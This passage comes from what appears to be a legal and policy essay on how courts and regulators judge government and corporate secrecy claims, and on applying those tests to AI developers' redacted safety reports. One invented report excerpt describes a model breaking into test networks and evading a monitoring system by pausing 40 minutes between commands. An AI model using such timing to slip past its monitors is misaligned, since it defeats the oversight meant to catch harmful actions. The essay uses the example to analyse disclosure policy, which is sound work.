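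The study found that the best predictor of disclosure was who the parties were. At the D.C. Circuit, panels with a majority of Republican-appointed judges had never ordered it. The study also suggests that judges may have a "secrecy heuristic", a tendency to believe a document more readily because it is marked secret. If so, private inspection has a drawback, because every document the judge inspects is marked secret.

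Perlin scored 106 government secrecy claims in decisions from 2010 onwards for the quality of the sworn statements behind them, and recorded whether the judge had read the documents. Judges upheld the claim 76% of the time when the statement was clearly inadequate and 85% of the time when it was clearly adequate, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges read the documents in only a small share of the cases, and doing so had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

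Inspection may still be useful. Judges rejected the government's claim outright in only five of the 106 cases, so the study could have missed even a large effect. Judges also tend to inspect documents when the agency has contradicted itself or seems to be hiding something, so the claims they inspect are probably weaker than average. For that reason, the government should lose more of the inspected cases even if reading the documents never changed a judge's mind.

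Published rulings could also hide the benefit of inspection, because an agency that expects a judge to read its file may first release the material behind its weakest redactions. Perlin left out cases in which the government voluntarily released more records, and cases that settle may never produce a published decision. Perlin doubts that the government changes its position very often. She estimates that the National Security Agency reverses about 0.2% of its security refusals and the CIA 0.7%. But she gets these numbers by multiplying the share of refusals that people appealed inside the agency by the share of appeals that succeeded, so they could be low because few people appeal. They are also weak evidence of what agencies do once they have been sued.

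Private inspection sometimes moves the adjudicator towards secrecy. In a case listed by the Department of Justice, a trial judge ruled in 1984 that officials had talked about a covert operation so openly that the State Department had to release its documents. The appeals court told him to read the department's classified statement in private, and he then reversed himself. The Commissioner did the same in Browning's case. Both may have been right, since secret evidence can be good evidence, but both had read a secret argument for withholding the information that the other side had no chance to answer.

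An agency could take a random sample of its refusals to release documents and have independent readers with security clearance judge each one, first from the public explanation alone and then from the document. The difference between the two sets of judgments would be a decent estimate of what inspection adds.

### Arguing blind and the risk of leaks

Panopticon, a blog by barristers who work on information law, describes requesters in closed proceedings as litigating "blindfolded and with one arm tied behind their back". Its post *Open justice and freedom of information* argues that a summary of the secret evidence doesn't help much, because the weak points are usually in the detail. The requester has to hope that the tribunal will think of the right questions.

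The judges who keep lawyers out reply that letting them in would achieve little. According to Panopticon's *Closed material and closed proceedings in FOIA litigation*, the Upper Tribunal in *Browning* reasoned that a lawyer who can't discuss the material with the client mostly contributes what he already knew, and could give the tribunal those points as questions in advance. This is a fair argument against admitting a lawyer who knows nothing about the subject, but a much weaker one against admitting an expert. An expert brings knowledge that neither the client nor the tribunal has, and may not need to consult the client to use it, just as Adams didn't need to consult Pickett to find a bug.

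There is little evidence about leaks. The listed ways a lawyer might let something slip are plausible, but the Court of Appeal's judgment doesn't cite an information case in which one of them happened. The same tribunal's rules already allow lawyers to see documents that it keeps from their clients because disclosure could cause serious harm. But a lawyer's slip would be hard to detect, so the absence of known leaks is only mildly reassuring.

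The harm a leak could do depends on the secret. In Browning's case, a leak could have caused some exporters to lose their bank accounts, and a leak of TrueAllele's code could have cost one company money. Leaking a correction to a method for growing a dangerous bacterium could do far more damage, and the person who leaks it would need to remember only one sentence.

Nobody can check whether the correction is already in print without knowing what it is, so someone outside the company has to read it to test the claim. A microbiologist who already works on the organism is probably the safest choice, since she could perhaps have worked out the correction herself. She is also the person most likely to notice if it is in a textbook. A campaign group's lawyer would learn the correction but could do little to test the claim. Some AI developers have already shown unredacted reports to METR, a research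 group that evaluates AI models, so outside inspection is possible in practice.

The requester can also help without seeing the page. Under guidance issued in 2012, a British judge may ask an excluded party to suggest questions to ask in their absence. A requester who has searched for published versions of a "secret" method would have good questions to suggest.

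## Releasing part of a document and setting an end date

An adjudicator who has read a withheld document can order the release of some of it. This often resolves most of the dispute, because few documents are dangerous throughout. US agencies must release any "reasonably segregable" part of a record after deleting the exempt parts, a duty known as segregability. Congress added it to FOIA in 1974, the year after the US Supreme Court refused to let judges search classified papers for passages that weren't secret. The duty applies to every exemption, according to the Department of Justice's *Reasonable Segregation Obligation*.

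### What counts as separable

In 1975 Mead Data Central, a legal database company, asked the Air Force for records on the Air Force's computerised legal research system. The Air Force withheld seven documents, totalling fewer than thirty pages. Many of them concerned its negotiations for a licence from the publisher West. An official swore that the documents had no factual parts that could reasonably be separated out. The trial judge read them in private and agreed.

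In the D.C. Circuit's *Mead Data Central, Inc. v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1977), two of the three appeal judges disagreed with the withholding of a document that consisted entirely of offers and counter-offers between the Air Force and West. West already knew all of them, so they could hardly count as private deliberation inside the Air Force. The official and the trial judge had both missed this because they read the exemption too broadly, and private inspection of the document didn't catch the mistake. The dissenting judge made the fair point that even a bare list of offers reveals a negotiator's strategy.

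Under the *Mead Data* test, an agency must release non-exempt material unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material. An agency that claims it can't separate the two has to give its reasons, and should describe how much of the document is non-exempt and where that material appears. The judges said a court might accept a refusal if only ten per cent is non-exempt and it is scattered line by line, because separating it would cost a lot and leave a meaningless set of words. The agency needs much stronger proof if a large share is non-exempt and sits in logical groups.

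To apply the test line by line, the adjudicator divides the document into pieces small enough to hold one fact each. For each piece, the adjudicator asks whether the exemption covers it and, if not, whether releasing it would reveal a piece that the exemption does cover. The adjudicator then checks whether the remaining text still means anything. A judge may decline to make an agency extract disjointed phrases that contain almost no information, but shouldn't refuse to order a release because the information seems of little use to the requester. In a 2010 case summarised by the Department of Justice, a court let an agency withhold grand jury material in full because editing it would have been costly and left little to read.

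Judges need not do this work themselves if the agency has described the document properly. In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit suggested that judges could compare a random sample of withheld documents with the agency's descriptions, since an agency that expects this check is less likely to describe them badly. A regulator could check AI developers' redactions the same way with very little work.

The EU reached a similar rule in a different way. In 1997, Heidi Hautala, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the Council of the EU for a report on arms exports. The Council refused, predicting harm to relations with other countries. It argued that citizens had a right to documents, not to the information in them, so removing a few passages would mean creating a new document. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Council appeal against the judgment in Hautala* (2001).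 The court held that refusing to release any of the report was "manifestly disproportionate" because the Council could protect those relations by removing the harmful passages. It allowed exceptions where the editing would take an unreasonable amount of work. By then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) had made partial release the general rule.

Institutions also argue that what is left after the cuts would be useless. An EU court accepted this when Olli Mattila, a Finnish citizen, asked for documents about relations with Russia and Ukraine. EDRi's *European Court underlines public access rights* reports that he argued on appeal that the person asking should decide whether the information is relevant. He won on a different point. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-353/01 P* (2004) explains that the institutions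 had never considered partial release and could not give their reasons for the first time in court. Mattila was also right about relevance, and I think most requesters would agree, since a page that looks useless to an official may contain the one date somebody needs.

The same approach applies to companies' secrets. The logistics firm Schenker asked the European Commission for the file of a cartel investigation. The EU's General Court rejected nearly all of Schenker's arguments but found that the Commission should have released the parts that no exception covered, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court Partially Upholds Appeal Against Commission Decision Refusing Access*.

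### Replacing what can't be released

Sometimes the passage that has to go is the one readers most need. The claimant can then offer a substitute, such as a summary, a range instead of an exact figure, or a conclusion without the method behind it. Suppose an AI developer's safety report contains this paragraph:

> We asked the model to break into 20 copies of a company's network, and it got into 7. In 4 of those it used a previously unknown flaw in the login page of a popular office router, which we have reported to the manufacturer. Our monitoring system missed 2 of the 7 break-ins because the model waited 40 minutes between commands.

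Most of this needs no substitute, because an attacker can't use the numbers 20, 7 and 2 or the news that the developer has reported the flaw. Only the location of the flaw and the trick that beat the monitor need substitutes.

| Substitute | How the sentence would read | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "In 4 of those it used a previously unknown flaw in widely used office equipment." | Which product to worry about |
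| Range | "Our monitoring system missed 2 of the 7 break-ins because the model waited between ten minutes and three hours between commands." | The exact delay |
| Conclusion without the method | "Our monitoring system missed 2 of the 7 break-ins. We know why and have not yet fixed it." | Any means of judging how serious the cause is |

Giving a range for the delay protects very little here, because an attacker mostly needs to know that waiting works and can find the right delay by trial and error. Ranges work better for figures like the size of a dataset, where a competitor wants the exact number and the public doesn't. Releasing only the conclusion is the safest of the three options, but it still tells the reader that the gap is open.

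The claimant may also slant the substitute when writing it. For example, the claimant might use "widely used office equipment" to describe something the developer sells. Someone who has read the original should therefore compare the two. American criminal courts already do this with classified evidence. Under a 1980 law, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would prove, if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. An adjudicator could similarly ask whether someone reading the substitute for an AI report would reach the same view of the test as someone reading the original.

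Summaries and other substitutes for a full document work less well for scientific methods, because other researchers need the details. A plan to publish two H5N1 bird flu papers without their methods was abandoned in 2012. Freedom-of-information laws also don't generally require public bodies to write new documents. This is less of an obstacle under the AI laws, which already require developers to write summaries.

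### The mosaic argument

The mosaic argument is an objection to any partial release. Its best-known version comes from *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a dispute about MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research into brainwashing. The US Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of the researchers and of the institutions where they had worked.

The argument assumes that the reader may be a foreign intelligence service, which can collect everything in the public domain and employs people who are good at deducing identities from trivial details. A judge who sees one fact can't tell what it would reveal when combined with others, while the head of the CIA knows the whole picture. The Court took this reasoning from appeals court decisions of the 1970s and 1980. Its example was a CIA subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone can buy the journal, but a hostile government that learned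 of the subscription could keep the CIA from getting useful intelligence from it. Similarly, someone who knew what MKULTRA studied and heard that a particular institution had taken part could often work out which scientist had done the research.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by William Brennan, agreed that the lower court had got the law wrong but thought the majority had created a "boundless" category. He argued that almost anything in the CIA's files, including road maps and telephone books, might help an observer discover something about its sources. He also noted that the agency had refused to classify the names, even though the trial judge urged it to. The agency relied instead on a statute protecting intelligence sources, so it never had to show that release could damage national security, as classification would have required.

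Without limits, the mosaic argument would also abolish segregability, because any sentence left after redaction might help someone piece together a secret. Marshall accepted a narrower version, which would have protected information that could lead an observer to a source who had been promised confidentiality.

A claimant can supply the missing limit by describing the rest of the mosaic, in private if necessary:

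- which other pieces an attacker would use, and where they are;
- what the finished picture would reveal;
- why the attacker couldn't complete it without this piece.

The CIA could have done this. Naming a college nearly identifies the researcher if only three people there worked on the relevant drugs, but not if a hundred did. Many of the institutions had already disclosed their involvement, so the agency could have checked whether anyone had identified the researchers as a result. The sworn statement that the Court quoted in support was about damage to the CIA's relations with the institutions, not the risk of identifying researchers.

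AI tools that search and combine large numbers of documents probably strengthen the mosaic argument in one respect, because an amateur could do some of what once took an intelligence service. They could also weaken it, because withholding one fragment achieves little if a tool can reach the same answer from other public sources. An AI developer is well placed to test this by giving a model the public material with and without the disputed passage and comparing the results. The test would need a model that hadn't seen the secret in training.

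### Setting a date

A good reason for secrecy may not last. Under the European Parliament and Council regulation, an exception to public access applies only for as long as the document's content justifies it, and normally for no more than thirty years. Personal, commercial and classified information can be withheld for longer.

The US Code of Federal Regulations sets an automatic date for classified records of permanent historical value. They are declassified at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency has an approved exemption. Further dates follow at 50 and 75 years. Before the date, someone has to request a record's release, but afterward the agency has to justify keeping it secret. The prospect of a deadline can also prompt action. *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, from ISOO, the office that oversees US classification, reports that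 a government appeals panel released newly declassified records about the 9/11 attacks in September 2026, on their 25th anniversary.

Officials are also supposed to choose a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. ISOO checked nine agency classification guides and found that one failed to specify the date or event properly and only one had no defects, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

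The appeals panel, ISCAP, consists of senior officials and decides by majority vote, so a single agency can't block a release. Anyone who has asked an agency to declassify a particular document can appeal to the panel. The figures below come from Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) and *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), and from a 2019 ISCAP presentation. The percentages are of documents, the years are fiscal years, and the first row is approximate.

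| Period | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2015 | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| 2017 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

Requesters do far better before the panel than in court, where they rarely win national-security cases. The comparison is rough because the panel's documents are often decades old and a small group of experienced researchers files many of the appeals, as the subtitle of LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) suggests. Still, the panel often overrules the officials who refused release, even though its members know at least as much about threats as those officials do. This weakens the argument that judges should defer to agencies because agencies are the experts.

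The panel is also very slow. In 2019 it decided 24 appeals and had 1,286 waiting, a backlog that would take more than fifty years to clear at that rate. In August 2026 it released 38 documents in an appeal numbered 2008-026. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than half of the current backlog of over 1,200 appeals exists because an agency missed its own deadline.

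New procedures from ISOO (2026) make the panel's rulings precedents that agencies must write into their guides, which could settle many similar disputes at once. The panel can also send a case back to an agency that failed to answer a request within a year. The agency then gets another year, and the procedures include no penalty for missing the second deadline.

### Flaws that someone can fix

Software-security researchers use much shorter periods. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company that makes the product and publishes the details after a fixed time, whether or not the company has repaired it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a limit of 90 days. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days to publish the details of flaws that the company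 fixes within the limit, so that users can install the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days to fix it.

The deadline exists because secrecy removes much of the pressure to fix flaws. Companies used to leave reported flaws alone for months, and criminals can find the same flaws independently in the meantime. Publishing an unrepaired flaw does expose customers, and some, like hospitals with old equipment, can't update quickly. But unrepaired flaws are rarely published when companies believe the deadline will be enforced, and Google has reported that companies fix the great majority of the flaws in time.

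Once the fix for a software flaw reaches users, publishing the flaw adds almost no danger and helps other engineers avoid the same mistake. A reliable way to make a pathogen more dangerous is different, because it will work as well in ten years as it does today. A deadline for publication would not lead to a fix, since no one can change the underlying biology. US classification rules reflect this by exempting key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction from automatic release, even at 50 years. Such secrets should have no automatic expiry, but they should have a review date, when somebody checks whether the method has become public anyway.

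In the invented paragraph, the developer could name the router once the manufacturer has issued a repair, or after 90 days. The trick of waiting between commands is harder to classify. If the developer can adjust its monitor, the trick should stay secret only until that is done, but if every company's monitor has the same weakness, it may have to stay secret much longer. A phrase that gets past a model's safeguards is also hard to classify, because a company can correct a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

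US chemical companies' secrecy claims generally expire after ten years unless renewed. California's and New York's AI laws set no end date for redactions and require developers to keep the full text for only five years. After that, a developer could delete the only copy that would show whether a redaction was ever necessary.

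## Weighing security against the public interest

In some countries, an adjudicator who finds that disclosure would do harm must then decide whether that harm outweighs the good disclosure would do. Under this public-interest test, a document can be released even if everyone agrees that releasing it is slightly dangerous.

### Where the law allows a comparison

Most exemptions in the UK's information law are "qualified". A public body can rely on a qualified exemption only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so it must release the information if the two are equal. The exemptions for national security, health and safety, and trade secrets are all qualified. A few others, such as the one for information from the intelligence services, are absolute, which means they apply without this public interest test.

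The public interest means what benefits the public, not what people are curious about. Releasing information might show people why a minister made a decision, or warn them about an unsafe building. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that a body relying on several qualified exemptions may add together the interests behind them. Each exemption must still apply on its own, but several moderate reasons can now together justify a refusal.

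Canada has a narrower rule for companies' information. The head of a government body may release a company's confidential information in the interest of public health, public safety or the environment, if that interest clearly outweighs the company's losses, including damage to the security of its networks. But the rule doesn't cover trade secrets, and it doesn't require officials to release anything. Hattingh's proposed public-interest exception would add a stronger test to the AI laws, though only for trade secrets.

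Spain has the broadest rule of these countries. Article 14.2 of its 2013 transparency law requires every restriction to be justified and proportionate, and requires the decision-maker to consider whether a greater interest justifies access. The same test applies to national security and intellectual property.

Most US exemptions don't require weighing the public interest. Judges weigh it when release would invade somebody's privacy, but not when an agency shows that information is properly classified or is a company's trade secret. In the case about the Rio Grande dams, the exemption did not let the judges consider how the flood maps might help the people living downstream. The 2011 law that kept the Navy's explosives maps from Glen Milner does require weighing the public interest, but a Pentagon official does it.

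| | Security | A company's commercial information |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Weighed, except information from or about the intelligence services | Weighed, including trade secrets |
| Spain | Weighed | Weighed |
| Canada | No public-interest override | Officials may weigh it for health, safety or the environment, but not for trade secrets |
| EU institutions | Not weighed | Weighed |
| US | Not weighed, apart from some defence infrastructure | Not weighed |

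The benefit of disclosure, like the harm, should include only what disclosure adds to what is already public. A page about nuclear safety may add almost nothing if the rest of the report already contains what readers need to know.

### A discount that software decides

Spain has subsidised the electricity bills of poor households since 2009. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules, and everyone who received the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe's article *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* estimates that half a million people were refused although they might have been eligible.

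An applicant sends a form to an electricity company, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry in charge of energy. BOSCO checks them against official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies. The company has to follow the result, and BOSCO gives no reasons when it rejects someone.

Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, began hearing from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't answer, and Spanish law treats silence as a refusal.

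Civio complained to the Transparency Council, Spain's information regulator. In February 2019 the council rejected the ministry's security claim because the ministry had barely argued it, and ordered the release of the specification and test results. But it let the ministry withhold the code because it was intellectual property.

The released documents helped Civio show that BOSCO was turning down some widows who were entitled to the discount and asking large families for a consent form that the rules didn't require. Civio reported these problems to the government and sued for the code to find out whether there were more errors.

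### The attacks the ministry predicted

In court the ministry made its security claim again, this time with evidence. The main document was a report of December 2019 by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. He argued that someone who studied the code could find a flaw that nobody else knew about. Antivirus programs wouldn't recognise the attack and the manufacturers wouldn't have issued a repair, so his staff might not even notice it. The intruder would then have time to do several things:

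- read or change applicants' records, including their incomes, their disabilities and whether they were victims of domestic violence or terrorism;
- try to get into the ministry's other databases;
- use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency;
- use the ministry's name for phishing or blackmail.

Almost all of this describes what an intruder could do after breaking in. The report gave little idea of how much more likely a break-in would be if Civio had the code. Some items don't depend on the code. Anybody who wants to impersonate the ministry can copy its logo from its website, as Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) pointed out. Civio also argued that the code shouldn't contain the passwords for the tax and social security databases. If it did, the ministry would have a security problem whether or not it released the code.

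The second piece of evidence came from the National Cryptologic Centre, the government's specialist body for computer security. It concluded that revealing source code objectively increases the severity of any program's vulnerabilities. It added that if the program handles sensitive data, the danger could extend to national security or to the people whose data it handles.

A trial court accepted these claims in December 2021, and the National High Court did so in April 2024. The report's author had answered questions at a hearing, and the appeal judges noted that Civio could have brought its own expert to contradict him. The judges also thought releasing the code would do the public little good. In their view, the subsidy rules determined whether a refusal was lawful, whatever the program did, and anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it by proving their circumstances. The trial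 judge added that the documents already released showed how BOSCO worked.

These are respectable reasons, and the point about expert evidence is a warning to requesters. But neither court weighed the danger of disclosure against its benefit. Together, the courts also ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs.

By the time of the second ruling, two things had weakened the government's case. The Transparency Council no longer opposed access, and the government had published the source code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, and invited programmers to improve it.

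### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025, Spain's highest court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The court couldn't reopen the facts in this kind of appeal, so it had to accept that disclosure would create some risk, but it could still decide whether that risk justified withholding the code.

The judges started from the cryptology centre's statement that disclosure worsens the weaknesses of any program. On that reasoning, every request for source code carries the same risk. If that risk were enough to refuse a request, nobody would have a right to any government program's code, and public security would be an absolute bar to disclosure, which the legislature had not made it. The centre had probably meant its general statement to strengthen the ministry's case, but a claim that applies to every program gives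 an adjudicator no reason to withhold the code of this one.

The judges also found that the ministry had not sufficiently characterised the risks. They thought any risks were confined to one narrow task, and the government's own lawyer had described BOSCO as merely an aid to the electricity companies. This is one of the less convincing parts of the judgment, because the lower courts had accepted that an attacker might get from BOSCO into other databases, and a small program can be a way into a large system. A better answer would have been that the ministry never explained how an attacker would reach those databases.

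The judges said that openness can also improve security. Officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and independent readers may find flaws early enough to fix them. They mentioned Radar Covid and guidance from European data protection regulators, who had wanted the code of contact-tracing apps made public.

That argument is plausible but general, and the court acknowledged this by describing both the benefit and the risk as potential. It had no evidence that anyone would find and report flaws in BOSCO in particular. But the law requires the government to justify secrecy, so if the predictions of benefit and harm are equally vague, the government has not made its case. AI tools that find flaws in code have since made both predictions more specific. They help an attacker who gets hold of the code, but they also let a ministry check the code before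 handing it over.

In favor of disclosure, the judges weighed several features of BOSCO. It determines whether people in poverty get help they are legally owed. No official looks at the case and the program gives no reasons, so applicants have little basis for a challenge. Because it is automatic, one mistake repeats across everyone in the same position. The judges concluded that the design documents weren't enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the rules.

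They gave all this extra weight because no independent authority checked that such programs worked properly. That is mostly right, though BOSCO had received some supervision. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency found that the ministry had broken the law by failing to offer applicants human review, assess the program's impact or tell people that a machine was making the decision. Its findings did not cover whether BOSCO applied the subsidy rules correctly.

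The ministry's intellectual property counted for less than a company's would have. Copyright exists largely so that authors can earn back what they spent, but the government had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell it. The judges added that conditions could easily reduce any remaining risk of misuse. For example, the recipient could sign a promise to use the code only for limited purposes, or accept a duty to keep it confidential.

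The judges raised these conditions when discussing copyright, not security, but the conditions fit security better. Someone who copies BOSCO to run their own subsidy scheme does the ministry very little damage. A confidentiality duty would keep the code from most potential attackers while still letting Civio report that, say, the program mishandles widows' pensions. The final order included no conditions.

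This compromise would be difficult under British law. British adjudicators treat release to one requester as release to the world, so they mostly ignore who is asking. This protects requesters who would rather not explain themselves, but it rules out giving a document to only one careful reader.

### Did Civio need the code?

The best criticism of the ruling is that access to the code had a smaller benefit than the judges thought. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, welcomes the ruling overall but thinks it rests on a factual mistake. The subsidy rules leave no room for discretion, since a person either meets the conditions or doesn't. An applicant or an official can therefore find BOSCO's mistakes just by comparing the person's documents with the rules. In his view the real faults were that BOSCO gave no reasons and that no official checked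 its refusals, and access to the code fixes neither.

He is right about the person who complains. But many people who get an unexplained refusal will assume that it is correct, and some of them will be wrong. Anyone who reads the code can find an error that affects all of them. The stronger argument against Civio is that it had already found two errors from the design documents. The code could then reveal only where the program departs from its design, and nobody outside the government knows in how many places it does.

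The ministry could also have offered a test copy of BOSCO and let Civio enter invented applicants. This would have caught many of the same errors while giving an attacker much less to study. When a claimant says that disclosure is too dangerous, an adjudicator should ask whether a safer alternative would serve the public as well. None of the Spanish courts discussed offering a test copy.

*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further than the judges did. It argues that a program that settles administrative decisions in advance functions as a regulation, so the state should publish it as it publishes regulations. On this view there is little to weigh, because a secret law is unacceptable however good the reasons for secrecy.

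### Winning without getting the code

At the end of 2025, Civio reported that it still didn't have the code. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed it over since. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits about digital rights, described a €25,000 grant to Civio for the next stage. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio will file new requests that rely on the judgment, including for programs used in social security and public employment services. It will also record the arguments agencies use to resist, and pick two or three cases to take to court.

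As Tahirí Moreno notes, the judgment directly settles only Civio's right to BOSCO's code. Its reasoning should influence other Spanish judges, but a ministry that wants to keep a different program secret can argue that its program is more sensitive, and a court would have to weigh security against the public interest again. Deciding case by case is also slow. Civio took seven years to win, far too late to help a widow with her electricity bill in 2018.

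### Counting Australia's votes

In 2013 the Australian lawyer Michael Cordover asked the Australian Electoral Commission for the source code of EasyCount, the program that works out who has won seats in the Senate. Voters rank the parties or candidates, and the program passes on surplus votes at fractions of their value through hundreds of rounds, so hardly anyone could check the result by hand. The public interest in seeing this code looks at least as strong as the interest in seeing BOSCO's.

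The Australian Electoral Commission refused to release the code for EasyCount, its vote-counting software. In 2014 the Senate ordered the government to produce the code, and the responsible minister declined, warning that publication could leave the voting system open to hacking. But when *Cordover and Australian Electoral Commission* reached a tribunal in 2015, the argument was about money, because the commission also used EasyCount to run elections for paying clients in competition with private firms. The tribunal found that the code was a trade secret and upheld the refusal.

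Australian law has a public-interest test, but it doesn't apply to trade secrets, so the tribunal never weighed the commission's small business against voters' interest in knowing that the count is right. Nobody had to prove the danger of hacking either. Spanish judges thought that public ownership weakened the claim to secrecy, whereas in Australia a public body's commercial sideline was enough to win the case.

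Still, Australians have other ways to check the count. The commission publishes the preferences marked on Senate ballot papers, without voters' names, so anyone can write their own program and see whether it gives the same winners. Researchers who did this with data from New South Wales found an error in that state's counting software that had probably kept a council candidate in Griffith from winning a seat in 2012. Since 2021, federal law has also required independent checks of the Senate software and a comparison of sampled ballot papers with the electronic records.

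The public cannot check BOSCO's results independently, because its inputs are people's tax and disability records. When a system's inputs and results are both public, the code adds little, so the case for releasing it is weaker. Spain's judges therefore had a stronger reason to order disclosure than Australia's would have today.

### A lie detector for the border

The EU paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Part of it was a program meant to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying to an animated border guard. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, doubted that this could work and thought it a threat to civil liberties. He asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for documents about the project's approval and results. The agency withheld much of the material, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the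 companies and universities involved.

In *Breyer v REA* (2021), the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour, though the details of the system stayed secret. It held that the agency had failed to deal with his request for the approval documents and couldn't treat general discussion of ethics and law as commercially sensitive.

In Breyer's case, unlike Cordover's, the judges weighed the public interest in disclosure, because EU law allows an overriding public interest to defeat a commercial one. They accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether it wants such technology and whether to pay for it. But they thought people could have that debate using the results that the project's members had to publish anyway, for example in scientific articles. They also noted that the project was research and that any use at real borders lay in the future. The European Court of Justice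 dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

The court was right to ask what the withheld pages would add to what people could already read, but its answer was too trusting. The companies and universities choose what goes into their articles, and those with a product to sell have little reason to discuss the travellers it wrongly flagged as lying. The court's remark about timing is also doubtful, because the public can influence a technology most easily before anyone has bought it.

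### What applies to a private AI model

Information laws rarely apply to AI companies, but a legislature giving someone the power to review developers' redactions could borrow several of the Spanish court's reasons.

A risk common to all disclosures should not justify secrecy about AI either. Describing any safety filter, at any company, helps people who want to get past it. If that were enough to justify secrecy, developers could withhold every description of how they prevent misuse, and laws that require them to publish one would be pointless. A developer should have to show how the specific passage it wants to withhold would help an attacker.

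The idea that scrutiny improves security applies partly to AI. Outside readers may help a developer by finding a weakness in its filter before attackers do, but they can't make the text of a dangerous biological method safer in the same way.

Conditions on use may suit AI better than they suited BOSCO. A developer's main commercial worry is its competitors, and a signed promise works well to restrain anyone with a reputation and money to lose. It won't stop a person who is planning a crime, so whoever sets the conditions also has to choose the reader carefully.

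Whether AI companies lack an independent supervisor depends on the jurisdiction. In California, publication is almost the only check on them. In the EU, the AI Office already reads the full reports of companies that have signed the Code of Practice, which weakens the argument for publishing them in full. Companies that dislike publishing therefore have a reason to welcome inspection, if the inspectors are competent.

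Other parts of the judgment depend on circumstances particular to the state. Spanish authorities must give reasons for decisions that go against people, and people can apply only to their own government for an electricity discount. A private developer has no such duty to its users, who can switch to another chatbot. The developer's intellectual property also deserves full weight, because it spent its own money and has competitors.

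The public has an interest in a developer's safety tests because a dangerous model could hurt people who have never used it and had no say in how the company built it. They are in a similar position to Milner and his neighbours. Their interest is at least as serious as an applicant's interest in a discount, although the harm they fear is less certain.

The hardest case is a government that uses a private company's model to decide who gets a benefit. All the rights-based reasons for access still apply, and only the argument from state ownership does not. Tahirí Moreno thinks confidentiality conditions could justify access even to software the state does not own.

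But with a large language model, an outsider would learn far more from the agency's instructions to the model, the model's error rates and permission to run test cases than from the source code. A programmer can compare BOSCO's rules with the regulations line by line, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them and tell whether the model treats widows correctly. The instructions, error rates and test access would also be much safer to release than the numbers, which a thief could use to run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

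## Information that could help someone cause mass harm

Once a method for making a weapon is published, a ministry can't fix the problem the way it can fix a flaw in a program like BOSCO. In the US, officials and their advisers have tried to keep three kinds of dangerous information from the public: the design of the hydrogen bomb, the worst accidents that chemical plants could have, and the changes that let a bird flu virus spread through the air. Enough time has passed since all three disputes to compare the predictions made then with what happened.

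### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote it, thought citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Officials decided that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers all data on the design of such weapons. The government used the mosaic argument to claim secrecy even for combinations of public facts Morland had found. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

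The case went to federal judge Robert Warren. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that he knew of no earlier injunction like the one the government wanted.

Both sides gave the judge sworn statements from eminent scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on nuclear weapons, stated that the ideas in the article did not appear in the public literature and that he didn't believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. Theodore Postol, a physicist who gave evidence for the magazine, relied on published sources, including an article by Bethe. Some of the scientists whose statements the magazine reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, and that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent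 scientists could work it out from public documents.

Warren considered a suggestion to appoint his own expert witnesses, but decided that they would only add to the opinions on both sides. He missed a chance to have a panel test the point on which the experts disagreed. The panel could have given the public sources to physicists who had never worked on weapons, and seen whether they came up with the same eleven lines. Livermore, one of the government's weapons laboratories, had run a similar experiment on the simpler atomic bomb in the 1960s, and its young physicists had produced a credible design.

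Warren instead proposed a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would have needed security clearance and had ten days to report on the disputed passages. He gave the two sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They didn't agree, and he banned the magazine from publishing the technical passages.

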